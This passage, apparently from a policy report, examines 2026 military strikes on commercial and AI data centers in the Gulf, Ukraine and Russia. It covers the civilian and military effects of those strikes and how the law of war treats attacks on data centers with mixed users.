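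A contract can change a data center's role without changing its workload. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, had agreed to put their AI on its classified networks. The announcement presumably did not immediately change the work at the companies' training campuses, but it gave rivals more reason to think that the models trained there would help American forces.

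Anthropic was missing from the list. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the company had been in a dispute with the Pentagon over ethical limits on using its AI for war and surveillance. US forces had reportedly been using Claude only weeks earlier. So the military value of the Indiana campus probably rose and fell within a few months because of negotiations in Washington, and satellite images could not have shown either change.

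### An illustrative one-gigawatt campus

Suppose a one-gigawatt campus uses half its power for commercial inference, 35 percent for training, 10 percent for business cloud services and 5 percent for military work. This split is invented for illustration. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus of this size costs about $41 billion. It would use as much electricity as 850,000 American households, based on scaling up his figures for a smaller campus.

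| Workload | Power | Rough comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial inference | 500 megawatts | Half a billion users, at OpenAI's ratio of users to inference capacity in late 2025 |
| Training | 350 megawatts | More than half of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2024 |
| Business cloud | 100 megawatts | Five conventional data centers |
| Military work | 50 megawatts | Two or three conventional data centers |

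Under the test of function, the answer depends on whether training counts as commercial or military. The owner could truthfully call 95 percent of the campus commercial. A rival government that regarded frontier AI as a strategic weapon would count training as military and, from the same numbers, call 40 percent of the campus military. The shares are also a poor measure of importance, since the 50 megawatts of military work might be used for choosing targets or processing payroll.

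Now suppose the operator overnight moves 30 percent of the campus from commercial inference to training. Training and military work together rise from 40 to 70 percent, so by the rival's count the site has gone from mostly civilian to mostly strategic. The electricity company might notice a change in the pattern of demand, but a foreign government probably would not.

If a strike on a data center is classified by its effects, the answer depends on when those effects are measured. Commercial AI users and business customers would lose service within minutes, and the armed forces might lose it just as quickly unless they had arranged a substitute. Losing training capacity would do harm more slowly, by delaying the next model. A strike would therefore look mostly countervalue in its first hours, and any counterforce effect might take months to appear.

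For civilians, the 10 percent could easily matter more than the 50 percent. If the business cloud includes a payment system, destroying the site may leave people who have never used a chatbot unable to buy food. The overnight switch to training wouldn't reduce that harm, because the payment system would still be there. So a site can become mostly strategic in function while the worst harm to civilians from destroying it stays the same.

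How a strike on a data center is classified also depends on the attacker's intent. An enemy already at war might attack only to stop the military work, which would make the strike counterforce by intent, while a strike meant to hurt civilian users would be countervalue. A government that attacked to stop the AI training there would be making a preventive strike, which aims to keep a rival from gaining a future capability when no attack by that rival is imminent.

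### What would survive

Destroying a missile in its silo eliminates the weapon, but destroying a data center may not eliminate the AI models trained there. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them, the accompanying software and suitable chips can run the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude for their customers, so destroying the Indiana campus would not delete Claude. A model still in training is more vulnerable, but developers save their progress at intervals. If they keep a recent copy elsewhere, they lose only the work done since that copy was saved.

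Chips can't be copied, though, which is the better argument that a strike could disarm an opponent. By Epoch's estimates, the Indiana campus held about 40 percent of the computing power that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Losing the campus would have slowed the company's research and left it short of capacity for its customers. Brookings warns that large training clusters are slow and costly to replace. Money might be the smaller problem, since $41 billion is about 18 days of American data center investment at the current rate, while a new grid connection can take years.

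The developer could also look for chips elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A government that wanted to keep a military program going could rent some of the remaining computing power, or requisition it in an emergency.

After an attack on the illustrative campus, the armed forces would need to find only 50 megawatts elsewhere, while the commercial AI service would need 500. The military would probably also get first claim on spare capacity. Its main difficulty would be that classified work can move only to approved sites, which may already be full. Even so, an attack aimed at the armed forces could well disrupt most of the civilian work for longer than the military work.

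How badly civilians suffer from an attack on a data center depends on backup arrangements that outsiders cannot see. A bank that runs a second copy of its systems in another region might be offline for minutes. A bank that has only stored backups must first find computers to run them on, which could take days if thousands of other customers are looking too. Some countries also require certain data to stay within their borders, which can rule out the nearest working region.

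AI services may have plenty of copies of a model's weights but few idle chips to run them on, since demand for inference appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A developer that lost one data center could pause research at its other sites and use those chips to serve customers, or it could continue the research and let customers wait. The attacker can choose which data center to hit, but the developer has considerable control over whether the loss delays its next model or disrupts service to the public.

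## What happened when data centers were attacked in 2026?

Armed forces bombed commercial data centers in two wars in 2026. Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf between March and July, and a strike in March hit a bank's data center in Tehran. Russia stepped up attacks on data centers in Kyiv in September, and Ukraine attacked much larger ones in Russia in October. Before that year, nobody had used military force against a public cloud, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a defense institute in London.

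### Iran's March strikes on Amazon

The Gulf war began in February with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, which retaliated against neighboring states that host American forces. Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones, which explode on impact, hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from firefighting (Chan 2026, *Iran’s revenge*).

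Accounts differ on a third site, in Bahrain. CSIS wrote that Iran struck it, Amazon said that a drone landed nearby, and RUSI attributed the damage to debris from a nearby strike. Amazon was best placed to describe the damage, but it couldn't know whether the drone was aimed at the site and missed or came down on its way to something else.

People in the UAE and the wider region lost banking, payment and consumer services. CSIS called the damage moderate and the disruption extensive. Chan called the disruption localized and limited, but was comparing it with earlier Amazon software faults that had spread worldwide, so both descriptions could be right.

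Amazon had designed its cloud to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three groups of data centers, called availability zones. The zones are separate but within 100 kilometers of one another. When one building fails, others in its zone normally take over. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that losing several buildings in one zone could leave too little capacity for all the work. Amazon advised customers to move out of its Middle Eastern regions.

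Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army, told state media that the strikes were meant to identify the sites' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. This justification is odd because attackers usually claim to know already that a target is military, while the Guards proposed to learn the sites' function from the effects of the strikes.

It is hard to see how that could have worked. The Pentagon would have had good reason to keep quiet if an American military system had failed that morning, and if nothing failed, the work might have moved to another site. Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of RUSI think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using these particular buildings. Iran had better grounds for suspecting Amazon as a company, which has long had contracts with the Israeli military and hosts the US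 military's Maven Smart System, made by the software firm Palantir.

Jarnecki and Sylvia suggest motives for the strikes that didn't depend on the data centers doing military work. The strikes damaged the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, and they hit an industry that has been driving the American stock market. They also made ordinary people feel the war when their cards and apps stopped working. Iran may have wanted all of this as well as a military effect. If it achieved one on March 1, neither side has made it public.

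### A bank in Tehran and a list of 29 targets

The strike on the Bank Sepah data center in Tehran came ten days later, on March 11. CSIS reports that the strike disrupted salary payments to parts of the Iranian armed forces and, citing the Jerusalem Post, that online banking stopped working, at least temporarily.

CSIS does not identify the attacker. In August, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article reprinted by Egypt Independent, reported that the United States had hit an Iranian data center in response to Iran's attacks. The data center was presumably Bank Sepah's, but neither account gives an official reason for the strike.

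This attack had the clearest reported military effect of any on a data center in 2026, but the effect was modest. Late pay may hurt morale, but it doesn't stop a missile crew from firing that day. Even the bank's military work is hard to classify as military or civilian, because soldiers' salaries also support their families.

On the same day, a news outlet affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. Six belonged to IBM, five each to Amazon and Microsoft, four to Google, and three each to Palantir, Nvidia and Oracle. Iran called them legitimate targets because of their association with Israel. It is unclear whether the list was a reply to the strike on the bank.

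The target list included offices as well as computing sites, according to RUSI. Nvidia mainly designs chips, and an office where its staff work is very different from a server running military software. Iran seems to have chosen targets largely by company name, with little regard for what each building was used for.

### Later attacks on Bahrain and the data Amazon lost

Iran may not have been aiming at Amazon in Bahrain on March 1, but it later attacked the company there on purpose. Egypt Independent reports that missiles hit an Amazon data center in Bahrain on April 30 and July 21, and that satellite images showed extensive damage. It calls the April attack the first on that site, which fits the view that the March damage was accidental.

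After the July attack, Iran said on Telegram that it had hit the site again because Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence. Amazon is one of four companies that share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, but the contract doesn't show that any military work ran in Bahrain, and Iran offered no evidence that it did. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that to Iran an Amazon building "might as well have an American flag painted all over it," and that data centers aren't marked to show that they hold military data.

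On September 15, six months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that customers' data in one of its UAE zones and in every zone in Bahrain was permanently lost, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. Engineers were still trying to recover data in two other UAE zones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the loss more narrowly, as data that customers had kept only at two of the three sites damaged in March. It quotes Amazon as saying that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

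If Meduza's zone-by-zone account is right, the loss in Bahrain is the more worrying one. Amazon separates its zones so that a fire or power failure in one leaves copies of data intact in the others. But a Bahraini business that stored its records in two zones would have lost both copies, and could have recovered the records only from a copy in another country.

### Threats against Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 leads the project, and its American partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that the site was a potential target. The video included a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight."

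The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had already come under attack during the war. Two people confirmed the location, which had not been public, to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished first phase could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced AI models.

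Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE would probably spread most of its planned data centers around the country instead of building them all on a single campus of 26 square kilometers. The first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, would still go ahead with some added protection. Officials were considering interceptors, jamming equipment, underground construction, and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

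G42 said work was progressing as planned but that the project's details were under continuous review. Reuters could not determine how close the government was to a final plan or how much the changes would cost. Other investors had begun to hesitate by then. Insurance brokers told CNN in August that some clients were thinking twice about new data centers and that some insurers were uncomfortable with the risk.

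Iran made its threats more explicit in October, during a lull in the fighting. The head of its Supreme National Security Council threatened to attack cables, data centers and AI facilities in the region if the war escalated sharply again, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Later that month, The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Iran had promised "no more red lines" if anyone attacked it again. US-linked data centers were again among the possible targets.

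These threats fit Schelling's argument about cities better than the March strikes did, because Iran can hold the half-built campus in Abu Dhabi hostage only while it still stands.

### Russia's strikes on Kyiv's data centers

Russia intensified its attacks on Ukraine's data centers and telecommunications in mid-September. It had long been bombing the country's power grid. The heaviest reported strikes on Kyiv's data centers began on September 23. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) records the damage day by day.

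On September 23, Russian strikes damaged data centers that housed equipment for two internet providers, and about 100,000 households in Kyiv had trouble getting online. Another strike damaged a major internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another, and briefly interrupted service as far away as Vinnytsia. Overnight, Russian forces destroyed a data center used by the hosting company MiroHost, then damaged sites belonging to two more companies, Datagroup and Cosmonova.

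Datagroup kept its services running from backup sites. Cosmonova had to shut down its damaged center, which took several television channels off the air, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Both companies said their customers' data was safe and no employees were hurt. By October 8, Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies.

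Russia's Defense Ministry acknowledged the campaign. On September 26 it said the data centers processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. The next day it said it had hit sites belonging to Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, which provided the military with high-speed internet. Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that the strikes had cut off Ukrainian military personnel and forced them into a "digital detox."

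Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads the Ukrainian parliament's subcommittee on cybersecurity and government communications, said the authorities had seen no evidence of damage to military communications or government networks. Both sides had an interest in promoting their own version. A Ukrainian official would be unlikely to confirm that a strike had worked, and the Russian ministry published nothing that outsiders could use to check its claim.

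The ministry's general premise was plausible. RUSI notes that Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, runs on a public cloud. But Ukraine has moved important data to several clouds inside and outside the country, so destroying a hosting company's servers in a Kyiv office building would be a poor way to stop Delta. The attack might have interrupted an ordinary internet connection at a headquarters, though probably only briefly. That would be consistent with the ministry's claim about Omega Telecom and Kyivstar.

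The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, interpreted the strikes as economic pressure. It noted that Russia had already stepped up attacks on Ukrainian ports, railways and warehouses, and argued that Moscow was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" because its 2026 offensives had failed. Ports and railways carry weapons as well as grain, so the pattern doesn't rule out a military aim, but the known damage fits the economic explanation better.

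Ukraine limited the harm partly because thousands of companies provide its internet connections and no single building supports the whole network. The institute expected repairs to raise prices for customers, while representatives of internet providers thought a nationwide shutdown was unlikely. President Volodymyr Zelensky approved additional protection for data centers on September 25 and retaliated two weeks later.

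### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six large data centers in four days. Yandex runs Russia's most popular search engine, a taxi service, food delivery, a payment system and a cloud business with about 64,000 customers. It also develops AI.

The first strike, overnight on October 7–8, started a fire at the data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and shut it down completely. On October 9, drones hit the data center in Kaluga and disabled part of it. The Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point described Kaluga as Yandex's largest data center, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). On October 11, a third strike halted all operations at the data center in Vladimir, east of Moscow. No one was reported hurt at any of the three sites.

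Zelensky justified the strikes on Yandex as retaliation. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters after the first strike (translated in Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). He said that Russia had attacked Ukraine's data centers and was still doing so. Unlike the Revolutionary Guards and the Russian Defense Ministry, he gave a justification that didn't depend on the target doing military work.

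Ukraine's General Staff announced strikes on military-linked sites the same day as the Kaluga attack, including a research institute for missile launch sites and a plant that makes components for cruise missile fuel. The claim about Yandex, however, came from Fire Point, whose statement was about modules and megawatts.

Retaliation may not have been the only motive. Ukraine had spent months attacking businesses that mattered to the Russian economy, including oil refineries and the warehouses of large online retailers. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes the Yandex strikes as the first in that campaign to target data centers. Zelensky's phrase "in kind" fits the type of target better than the scale. The Russian strikes had mostly disrupted individual providers, whereas Ukraine attacked a company on which much of the Russian internet depended.

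### Why so many Russian services failed

Yandex had regularly rehearsed the loss of a data center by shutting down one of its six and moving the work to the others, according to Meduza. With two sites closed and another damaged, the remaining ones didn't have enough spare capacity. After the third strike, Yandex put its cloud into emergency mode and told customers not to rely only on switching between Yandex's sites.

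Russians had trouble calling taxis, paying for things, reading email and ordering food. Some of Yandex's voice assistants and smart home devices stopped responding. The first strike also disrupted services at T-Bank, Russian Railways and the mobile operator MegaFon, according to user reports cited in Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026). Some arbitration courts reportedly had to cancel or postpone hearings.

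The Vladimir strike also disrupted services in countries that Ukraine was not attacking. Users in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia could not order taxis or use banking services afterward, according to the Russian outlet Astra, cited in ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026).

Russian law made recovery harder by requiring companies to store data in Russia. Ukraine, by contrast, had put critical data on servers in allied European countries, as the Associated Press notes in Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026). Yandex arranged for three competitors, including VK Cloud, to take in its customers. Later in October, Ukraine struck a data center serving VKontakte, a social network that belongs to the same group as VK Cloud. By November, Russian companies were looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to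 the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*.

On November 10, Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. The remaining 2.84 percent was lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates that the lost data could amount to about 100,000 terabytes.

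Most services were working again by mid-November, but full repairs to the buildings could take up to six months, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, cited in The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. It had changed its terms of service to exclude liability for drone strikes, so many customers may have to bear their own losses.

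### The supercomputers

Two of the three Yandex sites were mixed-use. They ran everyday cloud services and also housed the supercomputers Yandex used to train its AI models. Sasovo had two of these supercomputers, and Vladimir had the third, Galushkin, which was one of the most powerful in Russia.

Yandex did not initially say whether the strikes had damaged the supercomputers. By October 26 it had moved all three to a new location, which suggests that at least some of the hardware was worth saving. The supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, an American design that Russia would struggle to replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

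Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that the strikes had set Russia "far behind in the AI race." In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Connor Martin agrees that they would slow Russian AI but expects minimal effect on the global race. By the estimate of a university aligned with the Kremlin, Russia already trailed both leading countries, the United States and China, by up to five years. Its AI companies were also short of chips and electricity before the drone strikes began.

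The small size of the sites supports Martin's view. The three data centers had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, roughly 6 percent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. According to The Moscow Times, the sites hit in October made up about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity. If that figure refers to the three Yandex sites, Russia's data centers have a total capacity of about one gigawatt, the same as a single large AI campus.

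It is not publicly known whether the Russian armed forces used any of these machines. Zelensky suggested one effect on Russia's information war, that automated social media accounts had become less active, but others soon disputed this.

### Sberbank and VKontakte

Ukraine then attacked data centers belonging to two other companies. On October 14 it hit a data center and AI hub belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, at Balakovo in the Saratov region. Four days later it hit the VKontakte data center in St. Petersburg. Neither company said much about the damage.

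The Balakovo site was still under construction, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If so, the strike was the closest thing in 2026 to an attack on future AI capacity alone, since an unfinished data center has few users to cut off. It was not a preventive strike, because Russia was already at war with Ukraine and bombing it every day. The VKontakte strike looks very different, because running a social network is about as civilian as a large data center's work can be, although soldiers use social networks too.

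Ukraine's retaliation argument applies equally to the half-built AI hub and the social network. If the reason for a strike is that the enemy hit data centers first, what the target does hardly matters.

### Stated aims and observed effects

The table compares what the attackers said with what outsiders could observe.

| Attack | Stated aim | Observed civilian effect | Known military effect |
|---|---|---|---|
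| Iran on Amazon in the UAE, March 1 (Bahrain also damaged) | To identify how the sites supported enemy forces | Banking, payments and consumer services disrupted, and some data permanently lost | None made public |
| Strike on Bank Sepah's data center, March 11 | No official reason reported | Online banking down, at least temporarily | Military salary payments disrupted |
| Iran on Amazon in Bahrain, April 30 and July 21 | After the July attack, that Amazon served US military intelligence | Cloud services disrupted for months, and data lost | None made public |
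| Russia on Kyiv data centers, September | To disrupt Ukrainian military communications and intelligence | About 100,000 households affected in one day, and several television channels off the air | Russia claimed disruption, but a Ukrainian official said there was no evidence of it |
| Ukraine on Yandex, October 8–11 | Retaliation in kind | Taxis, payments, banks and many other services disrupted, and 2.84 percent of cloud customers' data lost | None made public, though Yandex had to move its AI supercomputers |
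| Ukraine on Sberbank and VKontakte, October 14 and 18 | No separate reason reported | Hard to distinguish from the Yandex outages | None made public |

Iran and Russia claimed military purposes, but the visible losses fell mostly on civilians. Some of that imbalance comes from differences in reporting. Cloud companies announce outages and customers notice at once when a payment fails, but armed forces conceal their failures. The last column would therefore look rather empty even if some of the strikes had achieved their military purpose.

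The lack of a public example is still some evidence against the attackers' claims. A government that had disabled an enemy's military system would usually want to publicize it, and Iran had months to point to a case. Bank Sepah also shows that a strike's military effects can become public.

None of these attacks hit a leading AI power on its own territory. Amazon is an American company, but its damaged buildings were in the Gulf, and much of the disruption fell on people there. Russia lost AI hardware that was important to it, but it is years behind the leading countries in AI. Nobody has yet seen how Washington or Beijing would react to losing a campus that was training one of the world's best models.

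Both wars were also well under way before anyone attacked a data center. On the day Zelensky explained the first Yandex strike, he was answering questions about Russian attacks on Pryluky and Kramatorsk that had killed about 60 people. Attacks had already set fire to refineries, power stations and apartment blocks in both countries. This makes it hard to separate the reaction to a damaged data center from the reaction to everything else, a problem that would not arise if a government lost one in peacetime.

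## When does the law of war allow an attack on a data center with mixed users?

Iran and Russia claimed that the data centers they attacked were doing military work, while Zelensky said that Ukraine was retaliating in kind. The law of war allows a state at war to attack a building that serves the enemy's forces if several other conditions are met. It almost never allows an attack just because the enemy hit a data center first.

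The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, covers how states fight once an armed conflict has begun, and it binds the aggressor and the victim equally. The UN Charter covers whether a state may use force at all. A government that bombed a rival's data center in peacetime would have to justify the attack under both the Charter and the law of war.

### Which states must follow the rules

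The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the page *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Russia and Ukraine are parties. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed.

Customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law, still binds those three. The Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives* describes the Protocol's definition of a lawful target as customary and binding on every state. The basic rules on civilian harm and precautions are also customary. Ratification matters more for retaliation, because the United States disputes that the Protocol's ban is customary.

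### The test, step by step

Under Article 52 of the Protocol, every object is either a military objective or a civilian object, with no third category for mixed use. Objects are military objectives only if they "by their nature, location, purpose or use make an effective contribution to military action" and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing them offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

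Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, explains the terms "nature," "location," "use" and "purpose" in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*. "Nature" covers things like warplanes, which are military even when parked. "Location" might apply to a data center inside a military base. For most commercial data centers, the answer depends on "use" (what the site does now) or "purpose" (what the enemy intends to do with it).

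A data center can fairly easily meet the requirement that it make an effective contribution to military action. In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Schmitt and Klaudia Klonowska count storing military intelligence, supporting operational planning and powering military AI as such contributions. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough, because the particular building has to serve the armed forces. Storing personnel files on park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers wouldn't count either.

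The size of the military share does not matter at this step. In Schmitt's example, a power plant that supplies a military command post qualifies as a military objective even if almost all of its electricity goes to civilians. The illustrative one-gigawatt campus would also qualify if the 5 percent of its power devoted to military work were used to choose targets.

The second requirement excludes more, because the advantage must be concrete and military. Economic loss or political pressure is not a military advantage, so neither qualifies. The commission that settled claims from the Eritrea-Ethiopia war blurred this limit by suggesting that effective pressure to end a war is itself a military advantage. Schmitt rejects that reading because it makes the word "military" meaningless. If he is right, an attacker cannot justify a strike by what Schelling called the power to hurt.

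Backups make it harder to judge the military advantage of a strike. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one of several copies of military data still gives a definite, though limited, advantage. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also assesses the advantage without regard to backups. This approach seems too favorable to the attacker, because if a military workload restarts elsewhere within seconds, it is hard to say what concrete advantage the strike has brought.

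An attacker who is unsure whether an object is military must presume that it is civilian. The United States accepts a version of this rule. According to *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, commanders must presume that objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

The Protocol prohibits disproportionate attacks, even on military objectives. An attack is disproportionate if its expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated." The Protocol gives no formula for weighing the two. The test is what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, so unexpectedly high civilian harm does not prove a violation.

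Attackers must also take all feasible precautions. They must verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must give a warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. A warning would let a bank move its systems to another region, but the armed forces could move theirs too, so attackers could often claim that circumstances did not permit a warning.

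The defending state must also, as far as feasible, keep military objectives away from densely populated areas and protect civilians from the effects of attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that armed forces avoid data centers with civilian users or use physically separate machines. If neither is possible, the forces could at least avoid data centers that hold critical civilian data, such as health and banking records.

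In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers (2026) argue that states have a duty to separate military and civilian data centers physically, just as they may not put a munitions factory in a residential area. UNIDIR treats the existence of this duty as an open question. The attacker keeps its own obligations even if the defender breaches such a duty.

### Three facilities

A cloud region reserved for the military is the easiest case. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting law professor at Harvard, told The Intercept that a center supporting the Pentagon's main cloud contract is targetable. That may be slightly too broad, since some work under such contracts is routine administration, and the legal test applies to the building, not the contract. But an attacker would usually have good reason to expect a military effect from striking a reserved region, and few outside customers would lose service.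 The main concern would be the people inside and nearby. UNIDIR notes that civilian engineers could lose their protection if running the site amounted to taking a direct part in hostilities, but whether it does is unsettled.

A military customer might rent only 1 percent of the machines at a shared cloud site. If it only stores recruitment brochures there, the site remains civilian. But if it analyzes intelligence for air strikes there, the building probably qualifies as a military objective, and proportionality becomes the main issue. The attacker would have to weigh the benefit of interrupting that work, possibly only briefly, against the harm to everyone else who depends on the site.

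Moffet and Travers think an attack on a data center with both military and civilian users may be indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They cite the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. It treats a cyberattack on an entire data center that is mostly civilian as unlawful if the attacker could have targeted the military servers alone. Klonowska and Schmitt treat the whole building as a lawful target, but would still require some attackers to consider a cyber operation that disabled only the military work.

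The third facility is a commercial campus training a model that might later have military use. It does no military work today, so an attacker would have to rely on "purpose." Schmitt writes that this requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the object militarily. Worst-case assumptions are not enough, and neither is the capacity for conversion to military use, which practically every AI campus has.

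Some American guidance is looser. The Pentagon's manual refers to "possible use in the future," according to the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026). A US Navy handbook gives the example of civilian runways, which could become military objectives once the enemy's military runways are out of action. An air force that has lost its runways clearly needs others and has few alternatives. A data center campus is harder to assess because the armed forces might run the finished model on a classified network hundreds of miles away and never use the campus itself.

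The attacker would therefore have to argue that the campus resembles an arms factory. Kalpouzos accepts one version of this argument, that a campus could be targetable while it is training a model that armed forces are using in their operations, for example by improving how the model classifies objects. He agrees with Klonowska and Schmitt that past training is not enough. So the Indiana campus would not be a lawful target merely because Anthropic had trained Claude there before US forces used it against Iran.

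The remaining case is a data center training a model that no army has used yet. To expect a military advantage from stopping the training, the attacker must predict that the training will succeed, that the enemy's armed forces will adopt the model, that it will help them during this war, and that the developer cannot finish it elsewhere from a saved copy. If each prediction independently had a 70 percent chance of being right, the chance that all four were right would be only about 24 percent.

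The law sets no percentage for when a military advantage is "definite." The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the "War-Sustaining" Debate* (2026) quotes a former Pentagon general counsel's argument, made about oil, that each additional link between an object and military action generally makes the advantage less certain and less likely to count as definite. Better evidence could show a more direct link. An intercepted order to install a data center's model in a particular weapon system next month would support the attacker's case much more than the Pentagon's general agreements with AI companies.

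The evidence also goes out of date. A civilian object that becomes a military objective regains its protection once the military use ends, unless there is good reason to expect that use to resume. An operator can change a campus's workload overnight, so a correct assessment of the site could be wrong two days later. A government that considers frontier AI decisive may find it intolerable to wait for good enough evidence, because the developer may have finished the model and copied it by then, but the Protocol makes no exception for that fear.

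### Can an attacker target the economy that pays for a war?

The United States interprets "military action" to include an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability. This could cover oil exports whose revenue pays for the fighting, even if the army uses none of the oil. Schmitt says most states and commentators reject this view. Nearly every productive business pays taxes or earns foreign currency, so the same reasoning could make almost any of them a target. The military benefit of cutting revenue also depends on markets and on how the government adjusts its budget.

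Casey Biggerstaff, who teaches law at West Point, defends a narrower version in his Lieber Institute article. He agrees that economic importance alone is not enough, but thinks an attacker can sometimes trace money from a particular facility to military operations. Ukraine's security service says oil extraction and refining fund about 90 percent of Russia's defense budget, and two Baltic ports reportedly handled nearly half of Russia's oil product exports. Biggerstaff thinks Ukraine might be able to show the necessary link for ports like those.

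This would be much harder to do for a data center, because an outsider could hardly trace the revenue of one Yandex building to a unit at the front. The broad reading would also be awkward for the United States, since a rival could use it to justify attacking American cloud companies, which contribute far more to the American economy than Yandex does to Russia's.

The law also requires an attacker to assess each object separately. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* applies this rule to 21 Ukrainian strikes on Russia's largest online retailer. Even if one warehouse was supplying drone parts, that would not make the whole company a military objective. Iran's list of 29 sites is defective for the same reason, because it is organized largely by company name.

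### Is a building one target or many?

If a site has several buildings, only those that serve the armed forces can be military objectives. Schmitt compares this to a fuel depot, where an attacker may hit the tanks holding military fuel but not the others. An attacker must therefore assess each building in a cloud region separately, even though customers see the region as a single service.

Lawyers disagree about how to classify a building that holds both military and civilian servers. Most treat the entire building as a military objective once any part of it qualifies. A minority, including Schmitt, think the rest stays civilian if the attacker can identify the military part and hit only that part. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* would instead separately assess the building with its support systems, the servers, and the data.

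For a missile strike, it matters more whether the civilian servers count in the proportionality assessment. The United States and Israel exclude from that assessment the civilian parts of a building that they cannot attack separately. Israel took this position after it destroyed the Jalaa media building in Gaza in 2021, arguing that Hamas's use of part of the building made the whole building a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count the damage to the civilian parts. If 5 percent of a building's servers are military, damage to the other 95 percent counts as expected civilian harm under the ICRC's approach but not under the American one.

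The gap between the two approaches is narrower than it looks from these numbers. Klonowska and Schmitt explain that both require attackers to consider foreseeable injuries and deaths that the strike indirectly causes. Under either approach, then, attackers must count a patient who dies because a hospital's systems have failed.

### Lost payments, hospital records and data

Of the harms from the 2026 attacks, the proportionality rule covers the most common one least well. Klonowska and Schmitt write that trouble accessing a bank account would not count under the rule unless it eventually led to physical consequences, such as severe hunger. Mere inconvenience never counts. Lawyers have not settled whether an intermediate harm, the loss of a system's ability to function, can count when nobody is hurt and no other object is damaged.

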